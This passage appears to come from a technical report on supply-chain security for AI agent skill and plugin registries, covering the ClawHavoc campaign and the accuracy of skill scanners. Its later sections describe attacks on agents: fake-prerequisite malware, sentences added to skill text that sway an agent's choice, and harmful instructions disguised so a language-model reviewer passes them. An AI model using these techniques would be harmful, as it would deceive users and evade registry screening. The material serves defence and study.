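Some requirements don't apply to every registry. For example, a registry without user accounts has no logins to protect. A site like skills.sh, which mostly indexes GitHub repositories, gets much of its account security from GitHub.

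No level requires a registry to identify publishers or to have a person read a package before listing it. A level 3 registry could therefore list a malicious skill from an anonymous author with perfect build records. The malware scanning at level 2 looks for things like known code snippets and hashes, which wouldn't match newly written harmful instructions in English.

### Proving control of a name

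The official MCP Registry is a public list of MCP servers. It mostly checks that publishers control the names they publish under. It stores each server's description and address, while the code stays on npm or another host. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, the registry's backers include Anthropic, GitHub and Microsoft. It is still in preview.

A publisher who logs in with GitHub gets names that begin with `io.github.` and their username, such as `io.github.alice/weather-server`. A publisher who owns a domain can use the domain in reverse, such as `com.example/`. The Model Context Protocol documentation describes how the owner of example.com proves control of it:

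1. The owner generates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one.
2. They put the public key in a TXT record, a piece of text in the domain's DNS settings. Only someone who can edit those settings can do this.
3. The registry's publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key.
4. The registry looks up the record and checks the signature against the public key. If they match, the owner can publish under `com.example/`.

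Someone who can't edit the DNS settings can put the public key in a file at a fixed address on the website. The registry doesn't follow redirects from that address, which presumably stops an attacker from using a careless redirect to substitute their own file.

These checks show who controls a domain today. If Acme lets a domain lapse, whoever buys it can publish under Acme's old name. The registry also tries every valid key it finds in the domain's records, so an old key that Acme forgot to remove probably still works for anyone who has the matching private key.

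The registry once let any member of a GitHub organisation publish under a name belonging to that organisation. It now lets only the organisation's owners do so, because otherwise any employee could overwrite the company's servers.

Controlling `io.github.alice` doesn't show that Alice has anything to do with the npm package in her entry. The registry's publishing guide therefore requires the package to include the entry's name in an `mcpName` field, which only someone who can publish the package can add. The registry looks for a similar label in container images, which are ready-to-run bundles of software. Corgea's *MCP Registry* explains that the registry skipped this check if the image's host returned a "too many requests" error, so an attacker could list anybody's public image under the attacker's own name. The flaw's severity is low, probably because it gave the attacker no control over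 the image.

Once someone publishes a version, its metadata can't change. That helps if the entry names a fixed version of an npm package, but not much if it gives the address of a remote server.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry leaves security scanning to package hosts and to the marketplaces that copy its data. It removes malware, but *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells readers to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" and allows servers with security vulnerabilities to stay. A company that allowed everything in the registry would know very little about each server beyond which account or domain it came from.

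### Reserved names

A registry can also reserve certain names for itself. Claude Code reserves names for Anthropic's catalogues, and Anthropic added `healthcare` and `first-party-plugins` to the list in version 2.1.205.

Reserved names prevent one kind of impersonation, but only at the level where the registry applies them. Individual skills have no namespace, so outside a plugin, a malicious skill can have the same name as a legitimate one (ramimac.me).

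### Trusted publishing and signatures

Authors often publish with a long-lived API key, which tends to end up in a file on a laptop or in a build server's settings. Anyone who copies the key can publish as the author. Trusted publishing removes the need for it:

1. The author tells the registry which repository and which build workflow may publish the package.
2. When the workflow runs, the build service issues a signed statement of which repository and workflow it is.
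3. The registry checks the statement and gives the workflow a credential that soon expires.

The MCP Registry accepts this kind of login from GitHub Actions, GitHub's build service. This is currently one of only two ways to publish under an organisation's name, because the ordinary interactive login doesn't give the registry access to organisation roles.

Trusted publishing shows which repository a release came from. It doesn't stop an attacker who can push to that repository, and by itself it doesn't record how the build turned source code into the released file. Build provenance adds that record, typically by naming the commit and the digest of the released file. A skill made of Markdown and Python needs no build, so its provenance can just be the commit it came from. Provenance is more useful for a plugin that contains a compiled program, which a reviewer can't easily compare with its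 source.

A signature links a set of files to a key, but someone still has to link the key to a publisher. OWASP recommends rejecting unsigned skills and gives sample code for the check. The sample's install function takes the skill, the signature and the public key together, so the check would pass if all three came from an attacker's page. The function also reads only one file, so a signature on SKILL.md wouldn't protect `fill_form.py`. A real loader should get the key from somewhere the skill's publisher can't edit, and should check a signature that covers the whole folder. Even then, anyone who steals the signing key can produce valid signatures.

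### Admission to Anthropic's directory

Anthropic's plugin directory combines several of these checks. A developer submits a GitHub repository, and Anthropic asks GitHub whether the developer's account can push to it. The developer also answers questions about what personal data the plugin handles and where it sends data. Anthropic then scans the newest commit, with three possible results:

- The version passes, and is ready to publish.
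- A finding sends the version to an Anthropic reviewer, who has to clear it.
- The version fails, and the developer sees which rules it broke.

By default, an Anthropic reviewer also has to publish each version that passes the security scan. Anthropic can relax this for a particular plugin, so that a reviewer publishes only the first version and later ones go live automatically if they pass. This saves work, but after a year of updates, most of what users receive may be text that no reviewer has read. If a later version fails the scan, the directory keeps serving the last published one, and further versions wait until a reviewer clears the plugin.

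Anthropic's website gives users a command that installs plugins from `claude-plugins-official`. The catalogue is "official" because Anthropic runs it, but outside developers wrote many of the plugins. Claude Code updates plugins from this catalogue automatically by default, according to Anthropic's installation guide. An administrator who allows the catalogue is therefore trusting Anthropic's review of other people's work.

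Anthropic also has a community catalogue, `claude-community`, which users have to add themselves. Plugins there have passed automated screening, and Anthropic pins each one to a specific commit, so a developer can't change what users receive just by pushing to the repository. Automatic updates are off by default.

### What the badges mean

Some plugins in Anthropic's directory have an "Anthropic Verified" badge, which means Anthropic has given them an additional quality and safety review beyond the basic automated one. Anthropic also says that its review has limits and that users should install plugins only from developers they trust, so users still have to decide for themselves which developers to trust.

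"Verified" means something slightly different for MCP servers in the directory, which Anthropic calls connectors. Anthropic lists new connectors as "Community" after an automated scan. It then picks some that seem especially useful, and reviewers test whether each of their tools works. Connectors with either label have to meet the same criteria, so a Community connector hasn't failed any of them and may just have fewer users.

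OpenAI also has a badge, "OpenAI Verified". According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, it identifies plugins that OpenAI has reviewed, together with "selected developers", for quality, reliability and usefulness. OpenAI doesn't list security as one of the review criteria, and it warns that the badge doesn't replace a company's own privacy, security or vendor review. A plugin may lack the badge only because OpenAI didn't select its developer. All plugins in the public directory must pass automated package checks, which are stricter than those for plugins that a company keeps in its own workspace.

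Administrators can export OpenAI's public catalogue as a spreadsheet that includes each plugin's verification status. The data may be up to 48 hours old, so the spreadsheet is fine for choosing plugins to review but too slow for reacting to a plugin that has just lost its verified status.

### ClawHub's publisher rules

At first, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub. OWASP reports that ClawHub had no code signing or security review, and that one account could upload unlimited skills. The age rule therefore delayed an attacker by only a week, however many skills they planned to publish. It might stop someone acting on impulse, or slow an attacker whose accounts ClawHub keeps banning, but an attacker can easily create spare accounts in advance.

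ClawHub has become stricter since then. By June 2026, OWASP was advising OpenClaw users to require a "Verified Publisher" for every installation and to use ClawHub's built-in malware scanning. OWASP doesn't define "Verified Publisher" in that advice. Before a company relies on that setting, it should find out whether ClawHub checks a publisher's identity or only that they control an account.

### Chainguard's hardened collection

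Chainguard, a security company known for its container images, takes skills from public registries and edits them before publishing its own copies. Its pipeline, which uses AI agents, checks each skill against rules on issues such as unrestricted shell access and overly broad permissions, and fixes problems one at a time. Chainguard links every published skill to a full record of the changes. When the original skill or the rules change, the pipeline processes the skill again.

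A sample report from Chainguard shows what this involves. It covers a skill from a GitHub collection that adds explanatory comments to code. The pipeline found that the skill implied permission to run the code, which adding comments doesn't require, and removed that permission. The report gives the exact commit of the original skill, the time of the change and the rule that applied. The catalogue entry gives a digest of the modified skill. Few other sources provide this much evidence about an individual skill.

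The report also has a line for files other than Markdown, which the pipeline copies "verbatim". The only such file in the sample was a licence, but in the PDF skill they would presumably include `fill_form.py`. Chainguard says its rules detect hidden commands and attempts to steal credentials, so the pipeline may well scan such scripts, but a user shouldn't assume it has repaired them. Another line counts the Markdown files on which the pipeline ran out of attempts, and a careful user would check that this number is zero.

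Chainguard's continuous updates make integrity harder to maintain because its example commands install the version tagged `latest`, which changes whenever the pipeline produces a new one. A company can keep the version it approved by installing with the commit tag that Chainguard also provides.

Here is how the examples compare:

| | Name control | Identity | Review | Provenance | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
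| Official MCP Registry (Model Context Protocol) | GitHub account or domain | None | Left to package hosts and marketplaces | Packages must contain the entry's name, which shows control but not how they were built | Covers each version's metadata |
| OpenAI Verified badge (OpenAI) | Not mentioned | OpenAI selects the developers | Quality, reliability and usefulness | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
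| Plugin directory (Anthropic) | Push access to the repository | A contact email | Scan of every version, and a person for some or all | Anthropic scans a commit in the stated repository | Users get the last published version until Anthropic's process publishes another |
| ClawHub's early rules (OWASP) | A week-old GitHub account | None | None | None | No signing |
| Hardened skills (Chainguard) | Chainguard's own web address | Chainguard, though the original author may be unknown | Automated rules, with a report | Original commit and a record of changes | A digest, if the user installs a fixed version |

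### Building a private registry

A company can avoid depending on somebody else's meaning of "verified" by running its own registry. This can be anything from a single git repository to a commercial product. If Acme wanted to offer its staff Paperworks' `pdf-tools`, the process might look like this:

1. **Intake.** A developer asks for the plugin. Someone records its address, the exact commit, its licence and the reason for the request.
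2. **Review.** A scanner checks the files first. Then a person reads the skill's text and scripts, and looks at what packages and web pages they use.
3. **Copying.** Acme puts the reviewed files in storage that it controls, so Paperworks can no longer change or delete what Acme's staff install.
4. **Approval.** A second person approves that one version and records its digest. The storage should refuse to replace an approved version, as Cable and Steindler recommend for public registries.
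5. **Distribution.** Acme makes the version available to everybody, or only to the teams that need it.
6. **Withdrawal.** If a problem appears, Acme stops new installations and removes or disables the copies people already have.

Approving a version number isn't enough in step 4. If a Claude Code plugin has a `version` field, existing users get an update only when that field changes. If a maintainer edits `pdf-tools` but leaves the field at 1.4.0, existing users keep the old files, while a new employee probably gets the edited ones under the same number. A digest or commit would show that the files differ.

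Commercial registries can do some of this verification. JFrog, which makes the Artifactory package server, scans each skill when a developer publishes it and signs a record of the result (*Agent Skills are the New Packages of AI*, 2026). The record proves that the scan took place and that nobody has altered the result, though the scan could still have missed something. JFrog can also sign evidence of where a skill came from, but uploads succeed without that evidence if the developer doesn't supply a key, so a company that wants provenance for every skill has to require one. Chainguard also offers private registries, where a company can keep agents on one version of a skill and return to an earlier one when something breaks.

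MCP servers need a separate arrangement, because the official registry doesn't list servers that only a company's staff can reach. Model Context Protocol (2025) expected companies to build private registries on top of the public data. The project publishes a standard interface for these registries but doesn't support companies that run copies of its registry software.

#### Distribution through Claude

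On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, an organisation's owners can distribute plugins to its members. According to Anthropic, Enterprise organisations can also let members with a suitable custom role do this. Anthropic allows up to 25 catalogues, each with up to 500 plugins. An administrator can make a plugin required, so that it installs automatically and members can't remove it. This is a good way to deliver a security tool, but a mistake in a required plugin reaches everyone.

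Organisations can turn on scanning for skills and plugins that people upload. If the scan returns "warn", users can still use the skill after acknowledging a caution banner. Acme shouldn't treat this scan as its approval step, since a hurried user can click past the warning.

To withdraw a plugin, a catalogue's maintainer can remove its entry and record its old name as `null` in the `renames` field, which is meant to apply the change for existing users. To be certain, an administrator can also turn the plugin off with `enabledPlugins`. In an emergency, the organisation can switch off Skills altogether. This removes every skill and plugin that Claude Code has synced from the organisation's claude.ai accounts, so the organisation would want to do it only briefly.

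OpenAI's similar import from GitHub needs more care because it brings in every valid plugin in a catalogue without separate approval, and daily syncs can add new ones later. By default, members can then install them. Acme therefore has to review each change in the GitHub repository before anybody merges it.

#### Read-only seed directories

Claude Code can also start with plugins already on the machine, in what Anthropic calls a seed directory. This is mainly useful for containers and build servers. A company downloads its approved catalogues and plugins once, while building the disk image, and sets the environment variable `CLAUDE_CODE_PLUGIN_SEED_DIR` to their location. Claude Code uses the plugins where they are, never writes to the directory, and doesn't update them automatically.

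Every machine that starts from the same image has the same files, and none has to contact GitHub first. Other programs could still alter the folder, so the company should also make it read-only in the operating system. To withdraw a plugin, however, the company has to build a new image and replace every machine that still runs the old one. This is easy for build servers that last ten minutes but much harder for containers that developers keep open for weeks.

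### Open and curated registries

An open registry can offer many more skills. Chainguard had just over 1,000 hardened community skills when it opened its beta to all users, while the counter on skills.sh later passed 1.5 million. Many of those are surely duplicates or abandoned, but someone who needs a skill for an unusual accounting program is much more likely to find it there. Updates also reach users quickly in an open registry, since an author can fix a serious mistake in the morning and have users install the new version by lunch, without waiting for a reviewer.

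Open registries also have no single curator who decides for everyone. Curators often exclude things for reasons other than security. Anthropic, for example, doesn't accept connectors that transfer money or generate images with AI models. These rules may make sense for Anthropic's directory, but a bank might need a connector that transfers money. The MCP project leaves most moderation to other registries that build on its list, so a bank and a school can each apply their own rules to the same data.

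Curated registries save users from each having to review the same skill. If 500 companies want `pdf-tools`, one competent review takes less work than 500, and most of the 500 would probably never happen. A curator can also require changes before listing a skill, which an individual user can rarely do.

Having people review every skill is difficult because it takes so much labour. By Xiong and Zhang's counts, ClawHub grew by about 34,700 listings between March and mid-July 2026. Reviewing each for half an hour would take over 17,000 hours, or roughly 30 people working full time for those four months. Reviewing updates to existing skills would add to that.

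Curators respond by automating the work or by limiting what they consider. Stacklok, which maintains a registry of MCP servers for its ToolHive software, combines automated scores with manual review and regularly repeats the automated checks. Its criteria include minimum numbers of GitHub stars and maintainers. These minimums are easy to check and filter out many abandoned projects, but they also count against good new servers that few people know about, and an attacker can buy stars.

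A company's own registry can be much smaller than any of these. If Acme's developers use 40 skills and each changes once a month, spending half an hour on each change takes 20 hours a month. One person with other duties could realistically do that, as long as the developers don't need a new skill every day. Acme could let developers search the open registries for candidates but allow their agents to install only from the company's own registry.

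## How well do registries keep malicious skills out?

Public registries usually remove malicious skills once somebody reports them, but are much worse at blocking them before publication. The best-documented failure is ClawHavoc, a campaign that uploaded many malicious skills to ClawHub in early 2026.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

The security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The Chinese antivirus company Antiy reports in *ClawHavoc* that the first malicious skill appeared on 27 January 2026 and that seven attackers uploaded 386 more on 31 January.

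The attackers disguised the skills as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and YouTube downloaders. Another 29 had names that resembled ClawHub's own, such as `clawhubb`. Their instructions included a "Prerequisites" section that listed a helper program for the user to install first. On a Mac, this program was Atomic Stealer, which steals saved passwords, SSH keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The attackers kept it on other websites, so the skills contained little more than directions for getting it. The documentation around these directions looked professional and was often 500 to 700 lines long.

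Koi raised its count of malicious skills to 824 on 16 February, when ClawHub had over 10,700 skills. Antiy had already counted 1,184 by 5 February, so the registry's growth can't explain why Antiy's number is higher. The counts differ mainly because Antiy went through ClawHub's upload history, which included skills that ClawHub had since removed, while Koi audited the skills it found listed. Antiy also counted packages, so it may have counted some skills more than once. Dividing Antiy's 1,184 by the 3,498 skills still listed on 5 February would be wrong, because most of the malicious ones were no longer listed.

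It is unclear how many people the campaign harmed. Antiy found 60 malicious packages still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) puts the total at 247,693 installations but gives no source, and at the time anyone could inflate ClawHub's download counts.

ClawHub responded by deleting skills and adding a report button. It now hides a skill automatically once three users report it, which is quick but presumably also lets three people hide a skill they dislike. Later in February it began screening skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines, and ClawScan, which reviews skills with a language model. Tencent also describes two simpler checks, one for dangerous patterns in code and one for signs of prompt injection (text meant to hijack the model) in SKILL.md. In June, ClawHub announced that NVIDIA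 would help with screening.

### Why estimates of the malicious share differ

Published estimates of the share of skills that are bad range from 0.16% to 80%, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Skills with flaws, such as a password the author left in a script, are far more common than malicious skills, such as one that sends the user's passwords to a stranger.

Snyk scanned 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* describes eight scanners that each look for one kind of threat, using both language-model judges and fixed rules. *Trust Without Verification* (2026) reports that 1,467 of the skills had some security flaw, 534 had a critical one, and 76 were confirmed as malicious. The headline of Snyk's announcement (2026) nevertheless refers to "1467 malicious payloads", about 19 times the confirmed number.

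Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, applied a much stricter test. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, two sites that index GitHub repositories, and narrowed them down in three steps:

1. They searched the instructions and scripts for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that collects passwords. This left 4,287 candidates.
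2. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded what it did. Of these, 762 did something suspicious.
3. Two researchers independently reviewed the 762 and confirmed that 157 were malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

The true number is probably higher, because each run lasted at most 60 seconds and a skill could delay its attack past that limit. When the researchers re-examined 413 unconfirmed candidates, they judged 1.9% to be missed attacks, which suggests around 80 more among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93% of the sample contained triggers that hadn't fired in time, and the paper doesn't establish how many of those would have done harm. Still, 0.16% is far below the 26.1% that an earlier study flagged as potentially risky.

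Results also depend on the sample. Liu and colleagues didn't cover ClawHub, and they collected their skills around the time ClawHavoc was starting. Even on ClawHub, *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among the 2,556 it audited, while Koi found 341 in a sample of similar size. The two audits may have examined ClawHub at different stages of its cleanup or used different criteria.

The 80% comes from *Trust No Skill*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 developed a method called Behavioral Integrity Verification, which compares what a skill declares with what it does. One set of tools lists the capabilities declared in the skill's metadata, out of 29 possible ones such as reading files or using the network. Another set lists the capabilities its code and instructions use. If the PDF skill declared only that it reads and writes files, but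 `fill_form.py` also contacted a server, the two lists wouldn't match.

Unit 42 checked 49,943 skills in OpenClaw's registry and found at least one mismatch in 80% of them. An automatic classifier attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it sorted to oversights, such as poor documentation, and 18.9% to hostile intent. Unit 42 also found that 5.0% of the skills combined several steps in a way that resembled an attack, such as reading a password and then sending it somewhere. It didn't run the skills, so these are candidates for review and not confirmed attacks.

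The breakdown by capability is more useful to a reviewer than the overall rate. The classifier classified 96% of undeclared attempts to manipulate the agent's instructions as hostile, compared with 10% of cases of undeclared file access.

| Study | Skills examined | What the study counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | 49,943 in OpenClaw's registry | Any mismatch between declaration and behavior | 80.0% |
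| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub and skills.sh | Any security flaw | 36.8% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | A critical flaw | 13.4% |
| Koi | 2,857 on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Unit 42 | The same 49,943 | A multi-step pattern that resembles an attack | 5.0% |
| Snyk | The same 3,984 | Confirmed malicious skills | 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | 2,556 on ClawHub | Likely malicious skills | 1.9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 on two index sites | Malicious skills confirmed by running and reading them | 0.16% |

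Even a perfect count of malicious skills would mostly measure how many copies a few attackers had uploaded. Without the 335 ClawHavoc skills, Koi's rate would have been 0.2% instead of 11.9%. In Liu and colleagues' study, one attacker accounted for 54% of the confirmed cases. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and traced 81% of them to two accounts. The share of malicious skills in a registry can therefore jump in a day, which makes past figures poor predictors of future ones.

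### What ClawHub's screening missed

Unit 42 also studied ClawHub from February to May 2026, when VirusTotal and ClawScan were its main defences, and found five malicious skills that ClawHub hadn't blocked.

Two of the skills posed as trading assistants and delivered a program that steals data from Macs. They appeared in May and used the same fake-prerequisite trick as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had published a description of it. ClawHub's automated audit had passed one and had no verdict on the other. The third skill contained known malware in a file so large that many scanners would skip it. JFrog had disclosed it in March, but users could still download the skill in mid-May.

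The last two contained no conventional malware for an antivirus engine to recognise. One, `money-radar`, gave financial advice and always recommended links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time from its own server. The other, `letssendit`, had agents pool cryptocurrency in the operator's wallet so the operator could buy a new token cheaply before anyone else.

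ClawHub deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined, so the five cases prove that the screening had gaps but can't be used to calculate its failure rate.

Tencent also found that a skill that had passed ClawHub's checks could give an attacker control of the user's machine. The skill's script fetched data from a remote server and ran it, so the harmful commands weren't in the files ClawHub scanned. The skill was described as a recovery tool for distributed systems, which made the downloads look normal. Tencent says its own scanner caught the skill by analyzing these actions together.

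### How accurate are the scanners?

A scanner has to be judged on both how many malicious skills it catches and how many harmless ones it flags. Guo and colleagues built the MalSkillBench test set to measure both. Its 3,944 malicious skills consist of the 703 real ones, 27 from the test suites of existing scanners, and 3,214 generated by a language model. The researchers ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it only if they could confirm the harmful behavior. For comparison, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, which they assumed were harmless.

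They tested 12 scanner configurations, including these:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 23.4% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 36.6% |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 9.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% |

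Scanners that use a language model catch more malicious skills because they can interpret a skill's text along with its code. They also raise more false alarms, since many legitimate skills install helper programs or ask for login tokens. VirusTotal's measured false-alarm rate is probably a little too low, because the harmless skills used to measure it had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

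The choice of test skills can completely change the ranking. On the 703 real skills alone, VirusTotal caught 87.9%, because most of them delivered malware that antivirus engines could recognise. It caught 99.3% of the skills that delivered such malware but only 9.1% of those that stole credentials directly. A registry that relies on VirusTotal is therefore well protected against a repeat of ClawHavoc but not against most other attacks.

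Newer tests show a similar trade-off. *SKILLLITE* (Ou, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on Liu and colleagues' 157 confirmed malicious skills and 299 harmless ones. The paper's own scanner caught 73.7% of the malicious skills and flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, while AI-Infra-Guard caught 87.3% and flagged 16.7%. SkillWard, another scanner, caught 60.7% of the malicious skills on MalSkillBench but only 7.1% here. Most of the competing scanners used a small language model, so some might do better with a larger one.

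Scanners that use only fixed rules also miss some kinds of malicious skills, and better tuning is unlikely to fix this. *SkillsMetric* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested one such scanner, which caught 93% of the skills that sent data to outsiders but none of the 11 that damaged the user's own files. The commands that wipe a project folder are the same ones an ordinary cleanup script uses. The scanner also flagged 1.75% of 138,133 real SKILL.md files, which it checked without their scripts, and the highest-scoring skills were mostly legitimate security tools.

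False alarms are a bigger problem than the percentages suggest, because malicious skills are rare. Suppose a registry lists 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, the rate Liu and colleagues found. If Sentry's scanner performed as it did on MalSkillBench, it would probably catch all 16 but also flag about 2,300 harmless skills. Reviewers would have to read roughly 150 flagged skills to find each malicious one. Snyk's scanner would flag only about 200 harmless skills but miss 11 of the 16 malicious ones. A registry without enough reviewers will be tempted to block only the most obvious cases and put a warning on the rest.

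### How a skill's text can help it spread

After a malicious skill gets into a registry, it still has to reach users. Saha and colleagues tested whether changes to SKILL.md alone could help a skill rank higher in search, be chosen by an agent over other skills, or pass the registry's admission review. They started with 100 popular ClawHub skills in five categories.

#### Search ranking

Many registries convert the search query and each skill's text into lists of numbers called embeddings, then rank skills by how similar their embeddings are to the query's. In one study, researchers added about 20 tokens chosen to make each skill match a likely query more closely. The altered skill outscored the original in 86% of comparisons.

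It also reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. Each skill was ranked against only about 20 others, so a random ranking would have put it in the top ten around half the time and in the top three about 15% of the time. The effect is therefore large for the top three but more modest for the top ten.

ClawHub also takes downloads into account. The researchers approximated its ranking with this formula:

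```
score = word match + embedding match + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)
```

Because of the logarithm, going from 100 downloads to 1,000 adds about as much to the score as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a new skill can catch up fairly quickly. With 579 downloads, the average in a sample of ClawHub skills, the altered skills beat the baseline in 74% of cases. With no downloads, they beat newly published skills 94% of the time at launch. That rate fell to 40% an hour later, presumably because the real skills had gained some downloads by then.

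#### The agent's choice

Next, the researchers gave an agent a task and two skills that were identical except for one sentence added to one skill's description. The added sentence was an exaggeration of what the skill could do, an instruction to use it, or a claim that it was well maintained or secure. They ran 2,000 trials on each of four models, including GPT-5.

The agent chose the altered skill in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with about half if the sentence had no effect. Exaggeration and direct commands worked best, but unsupported claims about maintenance and security also helped.

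The test probably overstates the effect in ordinary use, because real skills also differ in what they do. The models tested are no longer the newest, and later ones may be harder to sway. But an attacker who copies a popular skill and adds one sentence reproduces the test's conditions almost exactly.

#### Admission review

For the last stage, the researchers built a local replica of ClawHub's screening, which used fixed rules, a language-model reviewer and VirusTotal. They took 47 skills that passed every check and made two malicious versions of each by adding one harmful instruction. Then they tried four ways of disguising the instruction.

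ClawHub blocks skills it labels malicious but leaves "suspicious" ones available with a warning, so the researchers counted both clean and suspicious verdicts as failures to block:

| Treatment of the harmful instruction | Skills not blocked |
|---|---|
| No disguise | About 32% |
| Text that urged the reviewer to approve the skill | 36.5% |
| Smaller steps in a checklist | 66.3% |
| Routine business language | 73.9% |
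| A position beyond the part of the file that the reviewer read | 100% |

Arguing with the reviewing model barely helped attackers, but harmful instructions that resembled normal work got past it much more easily. The 100% result occurred because the model received only the beginning of a long file. A registry can fix that by having the model read the whole file in pieces.

A stricter policy would also help. None of the undisguised versions got a clean verdict, so a registry that refused suspicious skills would have stopped them all. But only 47 of the original 100 popular skills were in English and passed every check, so the same policy might exclude many skills people want. It also wouldn't solve the problem of partly read files, because 87.1% of the skills with such files were labelled clean.

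### Can users rely on popularity?

Users who can't judge a skill's code may look at how many other people have installed it. Orca Security found that anyone could inflate a skill's install count on a prominent skill marketplace, which it doesn't name, because the marketplace accepted reports of new installations without checking that they were real.

The researchers published a harmless skill, waited for it to pass the security scan, and then added malicious instructions. The marketplace scanned skills when they first appeared and again only when they reached a certain popularity, so it kept displaying the clean result. After the researchers inflated its install count to several thousand, the skill appeared on the marketplace's homepage, and real users installed it. The skill only reported each machine's network address and name, but it could have run other commands. The marketplace eventually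 flagged it.

Orca also found that installing a skill silently replaced any existing skill with the same name. In a second test, an apparently harmless skill had the agent install another, which overwrote a widely used skill from the marketplace's operator. The update command also refreshed every installed skill at once, so users couldn't review changes one by one.

ClawHub had a similar weakness. According to Tencent, the security firm Silverfort found in March 2026 that anyone could raise a skill's download count there without logging in. Silverfort used this flaw to push a fake Outlook skill to the top of the rankings. Tencent adds that OpenClaw's agent favoured skills with the most downloads when it chose skills on its own, so a fake count could mislead the agent as well as its user.

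### Should a company allow a whole public registry?

For most companies, allowing a whole public registry is probably a mistake. Suppose Acme's developers pick 40 skills at random from one. If 0.16% of its skills are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, the chance of getting at least one malicious skill is about 6%. At Snyk's confirmed rate of 1.9%, it is 54%. Developers don't choose at random, and sticking to well-known publishers should lower the risk, although an intruder can take over a trusted account. Letting agents find and install skills on their own could raise the risk, because an attacker can write text that influences both the search results and the agent's choice.

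Compared with having no allowlist, allowing a registry still keeps out skills from unlisted sites and gives researchers one place to report a bad skill. Liu and colleagues reported all 157 malicious skills they found, and the registries removed every one. That may be good enough for a hobbyist whose agent has no access to anything valuable. For a company, a takedown often comes too late, because a theft may already have happened.

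If Acme instead approves skills one by one for its own registry, it should check which scanner produced a clean result before treating that result as approval. If 1.9% of skills are malicious and the scanners perform as they did on MalSkillBench, a clean result from VirusTotal lowers the chance that a skill is malicious only to 1.5%. A clean result from Sentry's scanner lowers it to about 0.04%, though the chance could be higher if attackers test their skills against that scanner first.

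Sentry's scanner raises too many false alarms for a registry with tens of thousands of skills and few reviewers. Acme has only 40 skills to check, so it could expect about nine false alarms, and one person could read those nine skills in a day.

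## What happens when an approved source is breached?

An intruder who controls an approved source can get files past the allowlist without changing it, because the agent program compares addresses and the address is still the approved one. Whatever the intruder publishes there reaches the company's machines as an ordinary installation or update.

### Why the check still passes

Suppose Acme's allowlist permits Paperworks' own catalogue, `paperworks/plugins`, with automatic updates turned on. An intruder then steals a Paperworks developer's login.

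1. The intruder adds a step to the PDF skill that sends a copy of each form to an outside server. They also raise the plugin's version number, so that existing users get the change.
2. At the next automatic update, Claude Code compares `paperworks/plugins` with the allowlist and finds a match.
3. It downloads the new files, unless something else, such as a pin to a reviewed commit, prevents that.
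4. The next time somebody asks for a completed form, the model reads the altered instructions.

Nobody at Acme has to make a mistake for this to work.

The allowlist can even hinder recovery. If Paperworks loses its account and publishes a clean copy from a new one, Claude Code blocks the new address and keeps accepting the old one until an administrator updates the allowlist for both.

There are four main ways to take over a source, and they expose different people:

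| What the intruder controls | What they can change | Who is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| A publisher's account | Every skill or package that the account can publish | Anyone who installs or updates one of them before the publisher or registry stops it |
| An abandoned name that they have registered | Whatever people fetch from the old address | Anyone whose allowlist, catalogue or registry still uses that address |
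| A catalogue | Which plugins it lists, and where each one comes from | Everyone who uses the catalogue, even for plugins whose authors are unaffected |
| A registry's servers or keys | Potentially any listing or file | Potentially all of the registry's users |

ClawHavoc fits none of these rows, because ClawHub let anyone publish and the attackers didn't need to break into anything.

### A publisher's account

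The clearest recent example involved an npm package rather than a skill. The package, axios, is a JavaScript library for making web requests, with over 100 million downloads a week. On 31 March 2026, an attacker used a maintainer's npm account to publish two malicious versions (Tafani-Dereeper, 2026). Both required the package `plain-crypto-js`, whose name imitates the popular `crypto-js`. Installing `plain-crypto-js` gave the attacker remote control of the machine.

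The attacker had first tricked axios's lead maintainer through impersonation, a fake Slack workspace and a Microsoft Teams meeting. According to the project's own account, quoted on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026), this ended with malware on the maintainer's computer. From there the attacker took the npm login.

npm removed the two versions after about three hours. By then they had done a lot of damage. According to VentureBeat, the security company Huntress saw the first infection 89 seconds after publication and confirmed at least 135 compromised systems among its own customers. No administrator could have withdrawn approval in 89 seconds, and an hourly policy refresh would have been too slow anyway.

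Whether a company is harmed in a case like this depends largely on whether one of its machines fetches the package during those few hours. Agents make that more likely because they install so much software. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) reports research by Bloom Security, which found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company machine and up to about 350 on a developer's.

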